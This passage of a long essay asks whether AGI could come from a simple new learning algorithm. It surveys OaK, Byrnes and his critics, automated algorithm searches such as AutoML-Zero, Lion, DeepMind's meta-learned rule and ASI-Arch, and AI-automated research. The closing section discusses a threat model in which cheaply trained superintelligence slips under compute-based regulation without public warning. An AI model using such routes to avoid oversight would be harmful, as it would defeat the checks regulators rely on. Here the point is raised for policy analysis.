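The robot can then build further features from the ones that proved useful, and repeat the process. If this worked at scale, it would be the sort of cumulative learning and concept formation that critics find missing in language models. But nobody seems to have published results from a complete OaK agent. Researchers have tested several of the parts separately, mostly on small problems, and it is unclear how the agent should come up with good new features. Sutton said in 2025 that the biggest bottleneck was inadequate learning algorithms, so he agrees that something important is still undiscovered. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company that he and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded to build such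 agents.

It's hard to call OaK a single algorithm. MIT CSAIL's summary describes it as "rather meaty" and drawing on many separate works. An OaK agent needs methods for creating features, learning options, learning models, planning, and adjusting step sizes, and each could fail on its own. Together they might still fit in a few thousand lines of code with no knowledge of any particular subject. That would be simple by a generous definition, though considerably longer than microgpt.

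### Do language models learn from experience now?

Sutton's main objection to language models is that they learn what people have said rather than what happens. A model that predicts the next word of a recipe gets no feedback on whether the cake rose. The Decoder also reports his complaint that designers put knowledge into current models in advance and that the models can't learn continually afterward. He thinks this approach ignores his own Bitter Lesson.

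Supporters of language models answer that these models are now trained by reinforcement learning too, a point The Decoder makes in its account of "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton. When a model attempts a proof and a computer checks it, the model can learn from the result. Silver and Sutton themselves cite DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example of progress. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method, which is some evidence against the view that the two approaches are rivals.

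The reply addresses the charge that language models only imitate, but not Sutton's point about learning at runtime. Developers still choose the problems and end the training before release. Silver and Sutton want agents that follow one stream of experience for years and take their rewards from measurements of the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's resting heart rate.

Systems that learn entirely from their own experience are currently far narrower, though, than those that start from human text. None of them can explain a contract, translate a letter and fix a program. Sutton can reasonably say that laboratories have spent vastly more on language models, but AlphaZero had a great deal of computing power and still lacked a simulator for anything beyond board games. Pretraining partly makes up for this by giving a language model a rough idea of what will work in thousands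 of fields before it has tried anything. An agent that starts from nothing would have to learn all of that at the speed of the real world, or learn a world model good enough to practise in.

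## The search for a new algorithm, by people and by machines

Whoever finds a much better learning algorithm could make a fortune, and companies have spent billions of dollars on AI research. If such an algorithm existed, one might expect somebody to have found it already.

### Simple ideas that came late

Byrnes answers this objection in *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025). He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them many years earlier, but he gives examples of it happening, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands. He adds that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

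Suitcases and bats are weak comparisons because few people were trying to improve them. Byrnes's example, the Riemann Hypothesis, is a closer comparison because many excellent mathematicians had tried to prove it. He argued that their failure did not mean the proof had to be complicated. His example is now harder to interpret because the proof that Alpöge and Claude announced is enormous, but Alpöge's note describing the approach is short.

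The cost of experiments better explains a late discovery. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was trained on two gaming cards. At full speed, those cards would have needed about 3,000 years to match the computation used to train GPT-3. One H100 processor running at half its top speed would need about 170,000 hours, which costs around $350,000 at $2 an hour. If an algorithm needs that much training before it does anything impressive, small research groups have only recently been able to find out that it works.

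### Worse versions should come first

Ryan, a commenter on Byrnes's essay, thinks a much stronger objection is that somebody will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one. That version will waste computation, so it will first become useful on a huge cluster of processors, and developers may combine it with language models to get results sooner. Ryan expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) on a gaming card. He thinks that by then a system on a much larger cluster will already have automated big parts of AI research. He also points out that the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet today's systems took years of work to reach.

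Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to help the animal, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful on their own, though one part could still account for most of the value. Someone else replied that this might not help people copying the brain. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

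Byrnes accepts that early versions of a new algorithm will work badly. He thinks they will attract little attention until they can do something that language models can't, and language models can do a lot. After that point, he expects at most 30 person-years of work to remain before superintelligence. He compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well using other methods. Ryan replies that this comparison suggests language models will automate a good deal of human work before a new method overtakes them.

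The record in Go is mixed. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned entirely from self-play, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, with less than three times as much computation. Ryan thinks single runs make progress look too fast, and estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

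Even a factor of 300 may not cause much delay if the starting point requires little compute. Byrnes has in mind about ten H100s. Three hundred times that is 3,000, and large laboratories have far more. So the disagreement depends mostly on how inefficient the first useful version would be. Ryan suggests it might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime.

His objection is a better reason to expect a warning than to think nothing is left to find. Several existing systems could be weak versions of something better, including Google's Hope, the small recursive puzzle networks and AlphaZero's successors. Neural networks themselves often lost to other methods in the 1990s, and researchers can't yet tell which of today's weak methods will keep improving with scale.

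### Estimating the wait from earlier breakthroughs

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He asks how much would have to change, and his list of past landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multilayer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to long chains of reasoning (2024). He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

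To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will typically last about t more. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects an equally important idea in about nine years. For an idea as important as deep learning, he expects sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be only three years in the first case and five in the second. The figures follow from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two breakthroughs:

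P(next breakthrough within s years) = s / (t + s)

With t = 9, the probability that another idea as big as the transformer arrives is one quarter within three years and one half within nine, and there is a 10% chance that it takes more than 81 years. With t = 16, the probability reaches one quarter after a little over five years.

Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. But the formula can be badly wrong in a particular case. In 1976, nine years after his date for the multilayer perceptron, it would have predicted the next landmark for about 1985, and his list has nothing until 2010. The formula gives a delay that long a 21% chance, so this example doesn't refute it, though a handful of landmarks is too few to confirm it. More importantly, the next great idea might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two ideas, and the second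 depends on the first, a 25% chance within three years is too high.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might hardly change the pace of progress. He says laboratories won't risk one while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then progress would continue at about the same rate. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time went into building up scale, which now exists.

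This assumes that one of the proposals works and runs well on existing processors. This is also where Alexander and Byrnes differ. Both reject the idea that a limit on language models would mean AGI is safely far away, but Alexander expects a new method to continue the existing trend, while Byrnes expects a jump.

### Carmack and Sutskever

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on AGI. In early 2023 he told the news site Dallas Innovates that the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, which one person could write. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

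His reason was that the important advances of the previous decade had been fairly simple. The estimate of the code's length is believable, since Karpathy's small ChatGPT-style system takes 8,000 lines. The estimate of six insights is much less reliable, because nobody can count discoveries before making them. Past ideas also look simple partly because people have forgotten the many simple ideas that failed.

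In May 2025, Carmack presented a Keen project in which a program used a camera and a motor-driven joystick to play a real Atari console, so it had to learn in real time. He reported that the delay between seeing and acting, which most simulated games leave out, made standard reinforcement learning algorithms do much worse. This is a useful finding about existing methods, but it isn't one of the missing insights.

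Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020, then an age of scaling, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have helped with vision and movement, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which evolution could hardly have prepared them for. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people simply have better learning algorithms.

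He said he had ideas about the cause but could not discuss them freely. His company has raised about $3 billion and has not published a result that would let outsiders test those ideas.

### Sakana and Core Automation

Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company, announced its Frontier Intelligence Group in September. Its technology chief, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer. Sakana says it is looking beyond transformers because current systems state false information confidently, do badly in new situations and use a lot of energy, while brains learn continuously from much less data. The group does not rule out reaching AGI by scaling, but says even then people would want systems as efficient as the brain. It also expects the first step away from transformers may make performance worse.

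Its published work fits that expectation. In the Continuous Thought Machine, each artificial neuron has its own small network that processes the recent history of its inputs, and the timing of activity across neurons carries information. The 2025 version, which the researchers had not designed to set a record, got about 72% of images right on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Good conventional networks did considerably better.

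Another project replaces backpropagation with predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and adjusts its weights using local errors. Earlier versions struggled with deep networks, but Sakana reports training networks of up to 1,000 layers with a new version. If the result holds up, the method could help spread training over many separate processors, and it may be closer to what brains do. But it would not necessarily reduce the amount of data a network needs.

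Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and once thought reinforcement learning was the last piece needed for AGI. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article based on an interview, he thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini.

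Tworek changed his mind because progress on tests did not fully carry over to real work. Researchers design training tasks for the abilities they want and test models on similar tasks, so scores rise, but users bring vaguer problems and combine them in new ways. When a model fails, people at the laboratory have to collect examples and retrain it, because it cannot learn from the failure on its own. He wants an architecture that can learn during use, without the limited memory of a prompt or the forgetting that comes with fine-tuning.

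Like Byrnes, Anil thinks that the fixed number of layers holds transformers back, and he regards written reasoning as a slow and expensive patch.

Tworek may not be looking for one simple algorithm, though. He argues that the brain probably has several learning mechanisms, because learning to kick a ball involves trial and feedback, while learning mathematics involves reading definitions, comparing ideas and working things out in one's head, often without any reward. The argument is suggestive, but it relies on how learning looks from the outside. The same network can train on both text and rewards, so the two kinds of learning could still share one underlying rule.

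In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek says large laboratories keep improving the same design because they have to look strong at all times to keep users and justify the cost of processors. Very high pay also makes researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on odd ideas. 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, adds a technical reason. A new architecture used to require difficult code, and a promising small experiment then needed approval for a lot of computing power and a large team. Tworek thinks coding agents make such attempts much easier, and that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times faster.

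Core Automation wants models that need 100 times less data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that another new company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million for a similar purpose and might replace gradient descent. It estimates that people need 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. Neither company seems to have published a learning algorithm that comes close to its goal. Core Automation had no product as of May 2026, according to Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*.

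These founders know language models well, so their doubts deserve attention, but they also need investors to believe that the largest laboratories are missing something. Their departures show that some informed people think the current method is incomplete, though they disagree about what it lacks.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

Computers can also search for learning algorithms. In AutoML-Zero, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google (2020) evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying matrices. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The search started with all three parts empty, then repeatedly took a small random group of programs, copied the best one with a random change, and removed the oldest program from the population.

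The researchers tested the programs on simple tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs. Evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. It then added refinements that people also use, including noisy inputs and weights averaged over time. On full-sized images, the best program got 84.1% right, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model.

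This clearly shows that blind search can find a real learning algorithm, but people had found better ones decades earlier. The language also lacked loops, which made deep networks awkward to write.

Even for very easy problems, good programs were sometimes as rare as one in 10¹². At the search's top speed of 10,000 programs a second per processor core, 1,000 cores would take about 28 hours to try that many at random. Suppose AGI needs six insights, each as rare as those programs. The search needs about 6 × 10¹² attempts if each insight improves performance when it is added, but 10⁷² if nothing works until all six are in place. Whether partial versions are useful therefore matters as much for machine search as it does for the argument between Ryan and Byrnes.

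A later Google search produced a rule short enough to write down. Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023) evolved programs for updating a network's weights, and then simplified the winner by hand into an optimiser called Lion:

θ ← θ − η · sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

Here g is the current slope of the loss, m is a running average of earlier slopes, β₁ sets the balance between them, and η is the step size. (The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly.) Because Lion uses only the sign, every weight moves by the same amount. It needs less memory than Adam, the method that trained GPT-3, and it did better in many of the researchers' tests. But it is still a form of gradient descent, and nothing suggests it learns from far fewer examples.

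### A learning rule made of weights

DeepMind's search for a reinforcement learning rule went further. In temporal-difference learning, people decided what the learner should predict and specified the target for each update. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues let a second neural network make most of those decisions.

Their agent outputs probabilities for its next actions along with several lists of numbers that have no assigned meaning. The second network, called the meta-network, looks at what the agent did and what happened next, and produces a target for each output. In simplified form, there are two updates:

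θ ← θ − α ∇_θ D(target_φ, output_θ)

φ ← φ + β ∇_φ R(θ after its updates)

D measures the distance between the agent's outputs and the targets, θ and φ are the weights of the agent and the meta-network, and R is the reward the agent later earns. The first update teaches the agent to play, and the second improves how it learns.

The researchers ran this search on 57 Atari games with a population of agents, using 1,024 of Google's TPU processor cores for 64 hours. New agents trained with the discovered rule outperformed those trained with the leading human-designed rules, including MuZero's. A second rule, found using 103 games and other simulated environments, did better than the first on games that neither search had used. The meta-network had also put the unlabelled numbers to use, since some of them changed shortly before a large reward.

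This is the best result so far for automated discovery of a learning rule, because the rule worked outside the games that produced it and beat strong competitors. But the rule is itself a trained network, and no one knows a short description of it. People designed the outer procedure, which is short and uses gradient descent. If a search like this eventually led to AGI, "simple algorithm" would describe the search procedure better than the learner it produced. The agents still needed a reward and a lot of practice in each game.

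### 1,773 experiments on attention

In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which describes ASI-Arch, a system that used language models to search for new architectures. One model proposed a change to an architecture and wrote the code, another trained the network and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results to guide the next attempt. All of the designs were forms of linear attention, which needs less computation for long texts because it avoids comparing every token with every other token.

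The system completed 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 processor-hours, or roughly 11 processor-hours each. It started with networks of about 20 million weights and retested promising designs at larger sizes. Liu and colleagues counted 106 designs as better than the best earlier ones of this type.

The best designs combined several gated paths instead of relying on one mechanism, according to press accounts and the paper's descriptions. The paper's five featured designs, which include PathGateFusionNet and AdaMultiPathGateNet, typically send information along several routes, such as short-range filters and a longer-term memory, and use learned gates to control how much of each is kept. The designs recombine known parts. The researchers had a language model classify the ideas in the best designs, and it labeled under 10% of them original.

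Critics thought the title claimed far too much. AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players, while ASI-Arch made small improvements to small networks in one family. With so many attempts, some designs will look good by luck. If all 1,773 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would still tend to be more than three standard deviations above average. Retesting designs in larger networks reduces this problem, though those networks had only about 400 million weights.

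Liu and colleagues also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of winning designs rose linearly with computing time. A search that finds slight variations at a constant rate would produce the same straight line, so the result doesn't show that more computing time leads to more important discoveries.

Judging designs by short training runs is also a problem, because a search that starts with tiny networks may discard an idea whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. A better search would compare how fast each design improves as it gets larger, but this requires several training runs per design and much more compute.

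### Could language models find their successor?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on less tidy research. They gave the agents questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

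Two cases are a small sample, and authors may prefer an answer that resembles their own. Stronger models have also appeared since. Even so, the pattern matches Tworek's description, according to 许. He says agents carry out clear instructions extremely well but are not yet good at open-ended exploration or choosing precise hypotheses. He expects people to matter in AI research for at least another two years.

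The laboratories report much faster progress. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

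These figures are compatible with the rejected papers. Writing code and running experiments take up much of a researcher's time, so a model could do most of the work while people made the few decisions that determined whether it was worth doing. The share of code written by models is weak evidence of who had the ideas. A record of which proposals came from models, and how many of those led to a lasting improvement, would be more informative.

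Byrnes expects language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that he underestimates them. But a proof checker can reject a bad proof without any experiment, while a new learning algorithm has to be trained before anyone knows whether it is good. If its advantage appears only at great scale, each trial is expensive and the language model searching for it gets little feedback.

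If a language model found a much better algorithm, both sides could claim some support. GPT-style training would have been enough to produce a model that could find it, and the discovery would show that a better algorithm had remained undiscovered.

### Cheap training and rules based on computing power

Byrnes thinks a new method would go from looking irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in no time at all. If training needs only a few processors, he expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it. They would have little reason to release early versions, so the public might get no warning from products.

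Several laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AGI would take roughly 2 × 10²² operations, which is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one.

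On Ryan's account, the thresholds would work much better. If a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, a first version that needed 1,000 times as many would take 10²⁷, which is above both thresholds. Regulators would then see the new method at a large company before small groups could copy it. How soon small groups could do so would depend on how quickly researchers made the method more efficient and whether the company kept it secret.

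The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, but only if it knows the model exists. A rule based on capabilities alone would in principle cover an algorithm that needs little computation, but enforcing it against someone with ten processors would be far harder than inspecting a data centre.

Byrnes worries that campaigns against AGI focus too much on language models. A researcher working on a more powerful alternative can tell campaigners that he dislikes language models too, and sincerely present his work as the safer choice. Limits on large training runs could also increase interest in such work, because a laboratory that can't use more computation has a stronger reason to look for an algorithm that needs less.
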